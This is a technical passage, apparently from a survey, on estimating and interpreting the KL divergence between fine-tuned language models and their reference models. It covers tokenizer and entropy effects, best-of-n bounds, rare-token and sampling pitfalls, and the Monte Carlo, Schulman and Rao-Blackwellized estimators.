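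Byte-level probabilities make it possible to average the predictions of models with different vocabularies, and Phan, Amos and colleagues report that such combinations outperformed the individual models by up to 3.7%. The cross-tokenizer method also helped a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learn from a Qwen mathematics model through distillation, which raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.3% to 55.6%. However, scoring the full vocabulary would have been too slow, so the KL in that training objective covered at most five candidate tokens per position and is therefore neither the full next-token KL nor K.

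### KL per byte

Dividing K by the text's length in bytes gives a figure that doesn't depend on the token count. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) recommends this for comparing experiments that use different texts. Dividing by tokens works for models with the same tokenizer, but the byte count is the same for all models. For the same reason, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier divided by the number of words when they compared the losses of models with different tokenizers.

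KL per byte also has a meaning in data compression. A language model can be used to compress text by giving shorter codes to likelier texts. If one model generates the text and another is used to compress it, the KL is the average number of extra bits needed compared with using the model that generated it. A KL of 1,000 nats over texts averaging 972.3 bytes is 1.028 nats, or 1.484 bits, per byte.

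The study behind this recommendation compared 1,018 models, most of them with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each model computed the log-probability of the same 10,000 texts, which came from the Pile, a large collection of documents. None of the models generated anything. This avoids having to sample from every model and score the samples with every other, but it also means that the study couldn't average log-ratios over a model's own outputs as the definition of KL requires. It used a variance instead:

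KL ≈ ½ × variance, over the 10,000 texts, of the difference between the two models' log-probabilities

A rough argument explains the estimate. If r is the log-ratio of a text, the average of e⁻ʳ over the first model's texts is 1, because the second model's probabilities add up to one. When r is small, e⁻ʳ is close to 1 − r + r²/2, so the average of r, which is the KL, must be about half the average of r². When the KL is small, the average of r² is close to the variance of r, so the KL is about half the variance. The study also assumes that both models are good approximations of the distribution that produced the texts. The estimate is the same in both directions, although KL isn't.

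Some of the results are easy to believe. Meta's Llama 3 8B differs by 0.01 bits per byte from one lightly tuned version and by 0.33 from a more heavily altered one. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model differs by 0.36 bits per byte from its chat version, but by only 0.19 from a larger DeepSeek base model with a different architecture.

The largest values are more doubtful. The estimate for Google's CodeGemma 2B and a DeepSeek model is 4.87 bits per byte, even though both are built for programming. Uncompressed text takes only 8 bits per byte, so it is hard to believe that compressing one model's text with a code designed for the other would take 4.87 extra bits per byte. The approximation is probably inaccurate at that distance. The study also clipped the lowest 2% of log-probabilities, because extreme values would otherwise have dominated the variance.

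Even after dividing by bytes, these figures aren't comparable with the K of a tuned policy, because they measure how differently two models predict excerpts from existing documents, whereas K averages over the policy's own responses to prompts. If a policy learned only to begin its answers to math problems differently, it could have a substantial K and hardly move on this map.

### Whether a per-byte figure still depends on the tokenizer

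Researchers often call bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, a tokenizer-independent measure of quality. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, argue that it isn't one. Their test uses untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary about the same probability. Such a model needs log₂ V bits per token with a vocabulary of V tokens, so

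bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V

A model that gives every token equal probability has a cross-entropy of 8 bits per byte if its vocabulary is 256 single-byte tokens. With 65,536 tokens averaging 4 bytes, the cross-entropy is 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte. Neither model has learned anything, but the second vocabulary already contains common strings, so common text starts with a higher probability.

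Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest value at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text, again with untrained models.

This objection doesn't carry over directly to a KL between two models that share a tokenizer. K is the difference between two losses on the same text:

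K = reference model's average loss on the policy's responses − policy's average loss on them

An untrained policy and an identical reference model both have a loss of log₂ V bits per token, where V is the vocabulary size, so the difference between them is zero for every tokenizer. If tuning a trained model changes nothing, the KL divergence K is also zero, whatever the vocabulary.

Cancelling the head start has a cost, however. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can have all three of the following properties when two tokenizers give their untrained models different predictions:

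- With the tokenizer fixed, only the true distribution gets the best score.
- Models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models tie.

Bits per byte lacks the last property. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score restores it but gives up the second property, because models with identical predictions can get different results if their untrained scores differ. The result measures how far each model has moved from its own starting point, and K does the same with the reference model as the starting point. In an extreme case, two developers could train models from scratch with the two 200,000-token vocabularies until both reproduce the English text perfectly. The final models would define the same distribution over text, but their KL divergences from their untrained versions would differ by 0.88 bits, or 0.61 nats, per byte.

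Dividing the difference by the number of tokens makes the result depend more directly on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo show this with a measure that Tao and colleagues had used to choose vocabulary sizes. It subtracts the loss of a model that predicts each token only from how common it is, then divides by the number of tokens. Tao and colleagues had supported the measure by citing its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Most of that correlation came from pooling small and large models, and it fell to 0.057 when Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the differences between model sizes. In the same 56 training runs, the largest vocabulary scored best on bits per character at every model size, while smaller ones scored best on the per-token measure. A per-token KL has the same structure, with the reference model in place of the frequency model.

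The tokenizer can also affect K by changing how the reference model behaves. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored 49 trained models on four multiple-choice tests and split the loss on each correct answer into two parts, one for giving any of the listed options and one for picking the right option. Differences between tokenizers mostly affected the first part, which depends on whether the model answers in the expected format. They didn't measure KL, but it can be calculated for a simple case. Training a model always to use the expected format, and changing nothing else, gives a KL divergence of 0.7 nats if the reference model already does so half the time, and 3.0 nats if it does so one time in twenty.

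## How the reference model's entropy and the task set the range

Two policies can behave identically and still have different KL values. The answer format, for example, added 0.7 or 3.0 nats depending on how often the reference model already used it. Every KL value depends on the reference model in this way. For some prompts this puts a hard limit on K, and for others K can reach hundreds of nats.

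### Surprisal and entropy

The *surprisal* of a response is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. A response with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats. The log-ratio of a response is its surprisal under the reference model minus its surprisal under the policy. If we average both terms over the policy's responses, the second becomes the policy's entropy, so

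K = average surprisal of the policy's responses under the reference model − entropy of the policy

The first term is the *cross-entropy*. K is large when the policy's responses are unlikely under the reference model and have little variety.

A policy that always gives the same answer y has zero entropy, so its K is the surprisal of y under the reference model, −log π_ref(y|x). Since entropy is never negative, K for a prompt can't exceed the surprisal of the reference model's least likely answer.

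Training may also confine a policy to a set S of answers, such as all the polite ones, without making it settle on one. Within S, the reference probability of an answer is π_ref(S), the total probability of the set, times the answer's share of that total. The KL then splits in two:

K = −log π_ref(S) + KL(π ‖ reference model restricted to S)

The last term can't be negative, so K is at least −log π_ref(S) for any policy confined to S. K equals this minimum if the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the answers in S, as in OpenAI's example of sampling until a response falls in a chosen set. Beirami and colleagues show how to estimate K for this procedure without knowing π_ref(S). If the first acceptable answer comes on attempt M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals K on average. Success on the fourth attempt gives an estimate of 1.83 nats, and success on the first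 gives zero.

### A yes/no question and an essay

Suppose the reference model answers a yes/no question with "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. A policy that always gives the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference model. This is the highest value possible for a policy that gives only these two answers.

Now suppose the prompt asks for an essay, and the reference model writes essays of 300 tokens with an average surprisal of 1 nat per token. A policy that always produces the same typical essay has a K of 300 nats. Both policies are deterministic, but their KL values differ by a factor of more than 400.

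At a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, the yes/no policy has changed as much as it can, but an essay policy may have changed very little. For example, if half of the reference model's essays open with a question, a policy that always opens with a question and otherwise writes as before also has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats.

The KL divergence on a yes/no question can exceed 0.69 nats when the reference model assigns one answer a higher probability than the other. If it assigns "yes" a probability of 90%, a model that always outputs "yes" has a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from it, and a model that always outputs "no" has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. When the reference model has low entropy, the divergence is therefore small for a model that always gives the reference's usual answer and large for one that always gives a different answer.

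### Best-of-n when answers repeat

For n = 1,000, the best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 5.9 nats even on the 50–50 question, where K can't exceed 0.69. Beirami and colleagues use this case as their counterexample. If "yes" has the higher reward, best-of-n returns "no" only when all n draws are "no", which has probability 1/2ⁿ. K follows directly from that probability:

| n | Exact K (nats) | Formula | Estimate by Beirami and colleagues |
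|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

The formula is too high because it counts shifts in the ranking that don't change the answer. The ranking can be drawn as a line from 0 to 1 on which each answer occupies a stretch as wide as its reference probability. Here "no" occupies the lower half and "yes" the upper half. The formula measures how far best-of-n shifts the winning draw along the line. Part of that shift is towards the upper end of the winner's own stretch, where every position stands for the same text.

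Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds K by exactly the average KL between the distribution of the winner's position within its stretch and a uniform distribution over that stretch. This excess can't be negative, so the formula is an upper bound on K. Their proof assumes that no two responses have the same reward, but Mroueh reached the same bound without that assumption.

The error is negligible when answers rarely repeat. It is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent responses from the reference model are identical, and that probability is practically zero for 300-token essays. The error becomes large when n is well above 1/p, where p is the reference probability of the best answer. K then levels off near log(1/p), while the formula keeps growing. For a reference model that chooses evenly among L answers, K levels off at around n = L. Beirami and colleagues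 plotted this for L from 10 to 10,000. The limit is 2.3 nats for L = 10 and 9.2 nats for L = 10,000.

K doesn't always rise smoothly with n either. Another of their examples has five possible answers. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. As n grows, K levels off near 1.4 nats, because best-of-n almost always picks the best of the four common answers. When n reaches about 10,000, the rare answer starts to appear among the draws, and K climbs towards 9.2 nats.

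Their tighter estimate needs only n and p, where p is now the reference probability of the response that won:

estimate = (1 − p)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − p) − (n − 1)/n] + q·log(q/p)

Here q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that a response with probability p appears at least once in n draws. When n·p is small, the estimate is close to the old formula. When n·p is large, it is close to log(1/p), the surprisal of the winner. The estimate can vary widely if some winners are common answers and others are rare, so researchers would average it over several winners. It never exceeds the old formula, and Beirami and colleagues conjecture that on average it doesn't fall below the true K. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

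The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Beirami and colleagues tested four ordinary prompts on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, using the model's own log-probability as the reward. On low-entropy prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value of 2.0 nats at n = 20 was already clearly too high. They saw a similar pattern when the reward favored short answers.

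For some variants of best-of-n, n alone doesn't determine K, even when answers never repeat. *Soft best-of-n*, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) analyze in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, picks one of the n draws at random, with higher-scoring draws more likely to be picked. If the preference for high scores is very weak, the procedure nearly reproduces the reference model and K is close to zero for any n, but as the preference strengthens, the procedure approaches ordinary best-of-n.

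### Averages over mixed prompts

Because K is an average over prompts, a few high-entropy prompts can dominate it. For example, suppose a test set contains 99 yes/no questions, each answered 50–50 by the reference model, and one request for the 300-token essay. If training makes the policy always give the same answer to each yes/no question but doesn't change how it writes the essay, K is 0.69 nats. If training instead makes the policy repeat one typical essay but doesn't change its answers to the questions, K is 3.0 nats. The first policy has less than a quarter of the second's K, even though it changed as much as possible on 99% of the prompts and the second changed on only 1%.

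A KL penalty during training has the same imbalance. The penalty is larger for always writing the same essay than for always giving the same 99 answers, so a policy can lose all variation in its answers to short factual questions with little penalty.

For best-of-1,000 on this test set, the formula gives a K of 5.9 nats, but the true average is about 0.75. Beirami and colleagues point out that plots based on the formula therefore make best-of-n look worse than it is, since it may reach the same quality at a lower K than the plot shows. The size of the error depends on the mix of prompts, so it won't cancel when two studies use different test sets. Reporting K separately for each type of prompt would show much of this variation and needs no extra sampling.

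### Entropy on real tasks

Real prompts also differ widely in the reference model's entropy, which is a useful scale for K. Suppose we sample one response to each prompt from the reference model and train a policy to always give that response. The policy's K is then the response's surprisal under the reference model, which on average equals the reference model's entropy. K can exceed the entropy, because a policy could settle on a less likely response.

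Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, measured the entropy of whole responses for three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For each task, they sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, drawing each token from the 100 most likely at a temperature of 1. The table gives the entropy in nats before and after instruction tuning.

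| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.7 → 40.5 | 458 → 108 | 487 → 56.7 |
| Coding | 207 → 81.2 | 326 → 126 | 492 → 16.2 |
| Sentence completion | 826 → 112 | 969 → 188 | 1,084 → 513 |
| Story writing | 445 → 454 | 1,320 → 471 | 692 → 892 |

A policy with no variety left would repeat one response per prompt. If that response were drawn at random from the reference model, the policy's average K would be about 16 nats for the tuned Gemma model writing code and about 1,320 nats for the base Llama model writing stories.

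The two increases in the bottom row come from longer outputs. Tuning cut the Gemma model's entropy on stories from 2.08 to 0.80 nats per token, but the figures imply that its average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120. According to Cheng and colleagues, base models often treat a story prompt as a short text to continue rather than a request to fulfill.

Entropy can also vary within a task category such as coding. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had two models write the same seven operations in six code representations, changing only the representation named in the prompt. For every operation, both models had higher entropy per token in TVM IR, a compiler's intermediate language, than in CUDA, the widely used language for Nvidia's graphics processors. This is probably because the models were trained on much less TVM IR.

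Entropy also varies within a response. In step-by-step reasoning, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found high entropy at only a minority of tokens, often connecting words such as "however" and "because". Word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions had low entropy. Consistent with this, *Sparse but Critical* found that the positions RL left unchanged were mostly ones where the models were already confident. A long solution can therefore have fewer tokens that can change without adding much KL than its length suggests, because at most positions one token has nearly all the probability.

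### Base or instruction-tuned reference

Researchers may measure a policy's KL divergence from a base model or from an instruction-tuned one. The policy's entropy is the same either way, so the two KL values differ by exactly the difference in the average surprisal of the policy's outputs under the two references. Suppose a policy always opens with "Sure", which the base model does 1% of the time and the tuned model 90% of the time. That opening contributes 4.6 nats to the KL from the base model and 0.11 nats to the KL from the tuned one.

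Tuning generally lowers the reference model's entropy considerably. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the *branching factor*, the exponential of the entropy per token. A branching factor of 4 means that the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Tuned models typically had branching factors two to five times lower than their base versions, which is an entropy reduction of 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. At the start of a response, tuning could reduce the factor from 12 to 1.2.

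Most of that change may happen before RL begins. In one series of published checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested on story writing, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training with either DPO or PPO, a common RL algorithm, lowered it only to about 2.17. If the supervised model is the reference, K doesn't include the earlier, larger change. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause the larger drop, however. It reduced the branching factor more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model (42.3% versus 20.5%), but less in the 13-billion-parameter version (14.9% versus 25.6%).

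Subtracting one model's entropy from the other's does not give a reliable estimate of K. A policy that says "yes" 90% of the time and a reference model that says "no" 90% of the time have the same entropy, yet the KL between them is 1.76 nats. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) reports entropies that are easy to misread in this way. It scored reasoning text written by QwQ-32B with both QwQ and another Qwen model. For the largest group of tokens, average entropy was 1.27 bits under QwQ and 1.98 bits under the other model. The difference of 0.71 bits compares how uncertain the two models were at the same positions. Calculating a KL would require the probabilities that both models gave to the tokens QwQ actually wrote.

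### Sampling temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's next-token probabilities before sampling. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that at temperature 1 the reference model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1:

| Temperature | Reference probabilities | K of always choosing the common token | K of always choosing the rare token |
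|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 and 0.012 | 0.01 | 4.41 |
| 1 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

The policies in the last two columns are deterministic, so temperature doesn't affect them, but their K changes with the reference model's temperature. A KL figure should therefore come with the temperature used to compute the probabilities.

Lowering only the policy's temperature also produces KL, even without any training. If we sample the two-token model at temperature 0.5 and measure it against itself at temperature 1, the KL is 0.066 nats. Over 300 such choices, K would be about 20 nats, more than the 18 nats of the summarization policy of Stiennon and colleagues. Many training programs would report zero here, because they compute both models' log-probabilities at temperature 1 whatever the sampling temperature, and with identical weights every log-ratio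 is then zero.

Temperature matters less when a model's distribution is already sharp. Yang and colleagues compared sampling at temperature 0.6 from the tokens that make up the top 90% of probability with sampling at temperature 1 from all tokens. On science and mathematics exam questions, the base Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 78.0% under the first setting to 63.5% under the second, while the tuned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Under the first setting, the base and tuned models had branching factors of 1.31 and 1.28. Researchers using that setting could conclude that tuning hardly changes a model's entropy on such questions.

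*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that temperature had little effect on the entropy rate of generated text, for most models across a range from 0.3 to 1.5. The study measured entropy per word and compared it with that of human writing and speech. If the measure reflects next-token probabilities, this result is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, because flattening unequal probabilities always raises their entropy. More likely, the measure captures broad regularities in the text and is too coarse to detect the change. K depends on the probabilities themselves, so the finding is weak evidence that temperature can be ignored.

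### Model size

The size of the reference model seems to matter less than whether it has been tuned. Yang and colleagues varied the tuning, size and generation of Llama models, as well as the amount of detail in the prompt. Tuning had by far the largest effect on the branching factor in every task. Size and prompt detail came next on exam questions and news writing, while the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 mattered more for story writing. More detail in the prompt sometimes raised entropy instead of lowering it, for example when the prompt listed words to avoid.

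Under the cautious sampling setting, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base Llama models had branching factors of 1.35 and 1.31 on the exam questions. This is an entropy difference of only 0.03 nats per token, but it would add up to 30 nats over a 1,000-token answer. When researchers compare policies of different sizes, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did, each policy has its own reference model, so such differences can affect the comparison.

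Models of the same size can differ far more. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both have about 8 billion parameters, but Cheng and colleagues measured eight times as much entropy on mathematics in the base Llama model (458 nats) as in the base Qwen model (55.7 nats). The tokenizer can't explain much of this, since these are totals for whole responses. Differences in training data are a more plausible cause. If each model were trained to repeat one typical solution to each problem, its KL divergence from the base model would thus be about 400 nats higher for Llama than for Qwen.

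## Tokens the reference model rates near zero

A single token can account for most of K. Suppose a policy opens every answer with a token to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a million, and then differs from the reference model by 0.01 nats at each of the next 500 tokens. The first token adds log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, and the other 500 together add 5 nats. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a guide for users of its RL software, advises keeping the KL between 0 and 10, a range this policy would exceed with its first token.

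The cost also depends on how often the policy writes the token. Treating all the other tokens as one alternative can't increase the KL. So if the policy gives the token probability a and the reference model gives it b, the KL at that position is at least

a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

*SPARK* (2026), which trains a small model to draft tokens for a larger one, relies on this bound. When b is one in a million, the bound is 0.08 nats if the policy writes the token 1% of the time, 6.2 nats if it does so half the time and 13.8 nats if it always does. The bound grows slowly as b shrinks but has no upper limit. If b is exactly zero, K is infinite even for a policy that writes the token once in a billion responses.

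The same final behavior can therefore correspond to very different KL divergences. Raising the probability of Olmo's favored opening from 0.14 to 0.65 added about 0.68 nats. If the base model had given that opening a probability of one in a million, raising it to 0.65 would have added 8.3 nats, even though the tuned model would write the same responses.

It is less clear how often training promotes such unlikely tokens. *Sparse but Critical* found that RL mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model. Teaching a model a fixed format it has rarely seen probably promotes unlikely tokens more often.

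### Formatting and ending tokens

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for differences in behavior between two models by finding the positions where they disagreed most. It ran each response through both models, scored every position using the KL and the two models' entropies, and sampled 20 short continuations from each model at the highest-scoring positions. In one example, the models disagreed about the symbol that opens a displayed equation, and in another, about the marker for a heading. The search didn't turn up more interesting differences. The scores aren't in nats of K, but they show that the largest disagreements between two models can be about formatting.

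Chat templates are a similar case, because they separate the user's turns from the model's with special markers that may be rare or absent in a base model's training data. If a base model used as the reference gives an opening marker a probability of one in a million, a policy that always writes the marker adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence. The matching closing marker may add much less, because the opening marker is also in the reference model's context and may make the closing marker more likely. If its probability is one half, it adds only 0.7 nats.

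The ending token can matter as much as any of these. A policy that always stops where the reference model would stop once in a thousand times adds 6.9 nats. Programs pad the shorter responses in a batch, and Hugging Face suggests using the ending token for this, since most models have no separate padding token. If a program then skips every copy of that token when it adds up the KL, it also skips the one that actually ended the response, and the reported figure leaves out those 6.9 nats.

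### Sampling settings that distort the KL

In exact arithmetic, a language model gives every token a positive probability, so true zeros usually come from the sampling settings. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero. If researchers truncate both models this way, the KL is infinite whenever the policy keeps a token that the reference model drops.

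Many programs avoid the infinity by sampling from the truncated distribution and computing log-ratios from the full one. The samples no longer come from the distribution being scored, so the result can be negative. Suppose the reference model gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, while the policy gives them 0.3 and 0.25 and spreads the rest over many others. With k = 2, the program draws only those two tokens. Their log-ratios are −0.51 and −0.47, so the measured KL at that position averages −0.49 nats, whereas the KL between the full distributions is positive.

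A minimum response length has the same effect, because it forbids the ending token until the response is long enough. Suppose the reference model gives that token a probability of 0.1, the policy gives it 0.9, and both divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. While the ending token is forbidden, every token the program can draw has a log-ratio of log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2 nats. The KL between the full distributions is 1.76 nats, but the distributions the two models sample from are identical once the ending token is removed and the other probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

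Hugging Face's guide treats negative KL values as a problem for training as well as measurement. A negative value turns the KL penalty into a bonus, and earning that bonus can be easier than learning the task. The value turns negative when the policy raises the ending token's probability. The guide says the policy lowers it, but that would make the value positive. Hugging Face recommends turning off top-k sampling, top-p sampling and the minimum length.

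### Limited precision, truncation and clipping

Rounding can also create zeros. The smallest positive number in float16, a common 16-bit format, is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a probability of one in a hundred million is stored as zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Working with log-probabilities throughout avoids this. Another fix is to replace very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, but the minimum then limits the KL. For a token that the policy always writes and the reference model almost never does, a minimum of 10⁻⁸ gives 18.4 nats and a minimum of 10⁻¹² gives 27.6.

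Rare tokens also magnify differences between programs. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes RL on a trillion-parameter model, used one program to generate responses and another to compute the updates. The two programs gave slightly different log-probabilities for the same tokens, and this gap became severe when training amplified low-probability tokens. With no KL penalty, it grew without limit. If the policy's log-probabilities come from one program and the reference model's from the other, the measured K includes this gap.

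Some studies compute the KL over only a few tokens. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) took the ten most likely first tokens of a fine-tuned model's answer, rescaled the probabilities, and computed the KL from the pre-trained model. Rescaling removes the −log π_ref(S) term described earlier, which is the KL added by moving into a set S, here the ten tokens. If the pre-trained model gives those tokens a combined probability of 0.001, the rescaled KL leaves out 6.9 nats.

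*MoL for LLMs* (2025) describes a gentler method. It keeps the base model's 31 most likely tokens and pools the rest of the vocabulary, which for Qwen3 exceeds 150,000 tokens, into a single remainder. The probabilities still add up to one, and the result can never exceed the true KL. But the result no longer depends on which token from the remainder the policy chooses. If the remainder has a probability of 1% under the base model, a policy that always writes the same one-in-a-million token from it gets a KL of 4.6 nats instead of 13.8.

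Clipping applies the same idea to whole texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* estimates KL from the variance of log-ratios across 10,000 texts. A single text with a log-ratio 900 nats from the average would add about 40 nats to this estimate, more than the whole estimated KL of 28.8 nats between Llama 3 8B and one of its tuned versions, Tess-2.0. The study raised the lowest 2% of log-probabilities to a common minimum, so a text that falls below it for both models adds almost nothing, however much their log-probabilities differ. This makes the estimates more stable, but they no longer reflect the texts that at least one model rates least likely.

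Another option is to report medians. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) draws on the same collection of models and reports a median of 0.40 bits per byte between 66 fine-tuned models and their base models. It also treats the network up to each layer as a separate model. Between neighboring layers, the median was 3.0 bits per byte and the standard deviation was 13, so a few pairs must have had very large values, and an average would mostly have reflected them. Medians work well for summarizing many pairs of models, but the median log-ratio over one policy's responses isn't an estimate of K. In the earlier example about pets, the median is 1.79 nats and K is 0.774.

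### Jensen–Shannon divergence as an alternative

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the Qwen team used, avoids infinite values altogether. Its formula is

JS = ½·KL(π ‖ M) + ½·KL(π_ref ‖ M), where M = ½(π + π_ref)

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each model's distribution with M, the average of the two, and takes the mean of the two KL terms. M gives a positive probability to every token that either model can produce, so neither term can be infinite. This mattered for *Sparse but Critical* because it compared top-p distributions, and because memory limits often make it impractical to retrieve probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Jensen-Shannon divergence also has an upper limit, which keeps a few extreme positions from dominating an average.

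The table compares the two measures at one position, for a token that the policy always writes.

| Reference probability of the token | KL (nats) | Jensen–Shannon (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.526 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.665 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.689 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.693 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.693 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence hardly distinguishes a token with probability below about one in a hundred from an impossible one. It also doesn't obey the chain rule. A hundred positions at 0.1 nats each add up to 10 nats, but the divergence between the two models' whole responses can't exceed 0.693 nats. The measure is useful for finding where in a response two models differ, but its sum over positions can't replace K, and the best-of-n formula doesn't apply to it.

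### Three ways to estimate K

Even when K is finite, rare responses make it hard to estimate. Suppose 99% of a policy's responses have a log-ratio of 5 nats, while 1% derail into text with a log-ratio of 500. K is then 9.95 nats. A sample of 64 responses misses the derailed ones 53% of the time and gives an estimate of 5.0. One derailed response in the sample raises the estimate to 12.7, so no sample of this size can come close to the true value.

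The *plain Monte Carlo estimator* is the average log-ratio over sampled responses. It is correct on average, but individual log-ratios can be negative, and so can the estimate. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed adding a correction. If r is the reference model's probability for a sampled response divided by the policy's, the corrected value is

r − 1 − log r

The term −log r is the ordinary log-ratio. The correction r − 1 averages to zero over the policy's responses, as long as the policy can generate everything the reference model can. Their sum is never negative, because log r is never more than r − 1.

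*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposed a third method, the *Rao–Blackwellized estimator*. It still samples responses from the policy, but at every position it replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions. Replacing a random value with its average, given the text so far, leaves the mean unchanged and can't increase the variance. Each term is a KL divergence, so the estimate can't be negative.

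Here are the three estimators for a single answer in the pet example:

| Answer drawn | Policy's probability | Plain | Schulman | Rao–Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.20 | −1.099 | 0.901 | 0.774 |
| Cat | 0.20 | −0.405 | 0.095 | 0.774 |
| Parrot | 0.60 | 1.792 | 0.958 | 0.774 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.27 | 0.34 | 0 |

All three average 0.774 nats. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is exact here because the answer is a single token. In longer responses, it still varies with the text sampled from the policy.

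Schulman's correction helps most when the two distributions are close. In his test with two normal distributions whose KL was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of a single estimate was 20 times the KL without the correction and 1.42 times with it. At 0.5 nats, it was 2 times without the correction and 1.7 times with it. He also tested half the squared log-ratio, which is never negative but is biased by 0.2% in the first case and 25% in the second. Tang and Munos found that this squared version was more accurate than the plain estimator with few samples but less accurate with many, because its bias doesn't average out.

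The correction can fail badly when the policy has almost stopped giving an answer that the reference model often gives. Suppose the policy now says "dog" once in 10,000 times, "cat" 40% of the time and "parrot" otherwise. K is 1.19 nats. More than 99% of samples of 64 responses contain no "dog", and in those samples Schulman's estimator averages about 0.59 nats. When "dog" does appear, r is 6,000, and that one answer adds about 94 nats to the estimate. K is most sensitive to responses that are rare under the reference model, but this estimator is also sensitive to responses that are rare under the policy.

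### The GPT-2 sentiment experiment

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, a small older model. Their reference model was a version tuned on IMDB film reviews. They trained it further with DPO to write positive reviews, using a sentiment classifier to pick the preferred response in each pair. They used the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. The variances below are the squares of the standard deviations they report.

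| Estimator | Mean K (nats) | Standard deviation, 1 response per prompt | Variance | Standard deviation, 10 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| Schulman | 6.28 | 2.54 | 6.5 | 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.03 |

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator roughly halved the variance, while Schulman's estimator increased it about 250-fold. This instability was worst for neutral and negative prompts, where the reference model often continued with a negative review and the tuned model almost never did. Scaling the correction to minimize the variance removed the instability but gave no noticeable improvement over the plain estimator. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean of 6.28 to numerical instability. Missing some of the rarest responses would also lower the mean, as in the example with "dog".

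This is weaker evidence against Schulman's estimator as training software uses it, because Amini and colleagues applied the correction to the probability ratio of whole responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that common practice is to estimate the KL token by token and add up the results. The KL at a single token is usually small, and the correction works best when the KL is small.

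According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the token-level version is correct on average only if the tokens came from the distribution being scored. Otherwise it remains non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL. In the example with the forbidden ending token, the plain estimator gives −2.2 nats, which is at least a sign that something is wrong. Schulman's estimator gives 5.8 nats, which looks plausible but is more than three times the KL between the full distributions.

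The Rao–Blackwellized estimator needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Amini and colleagues point out that the policy already computes its own probabilities when generating text, so the asymptotic running time doesn't change. Memory may still be a constraint, as it was for the Qwen team.

### Estimators inside the training loop

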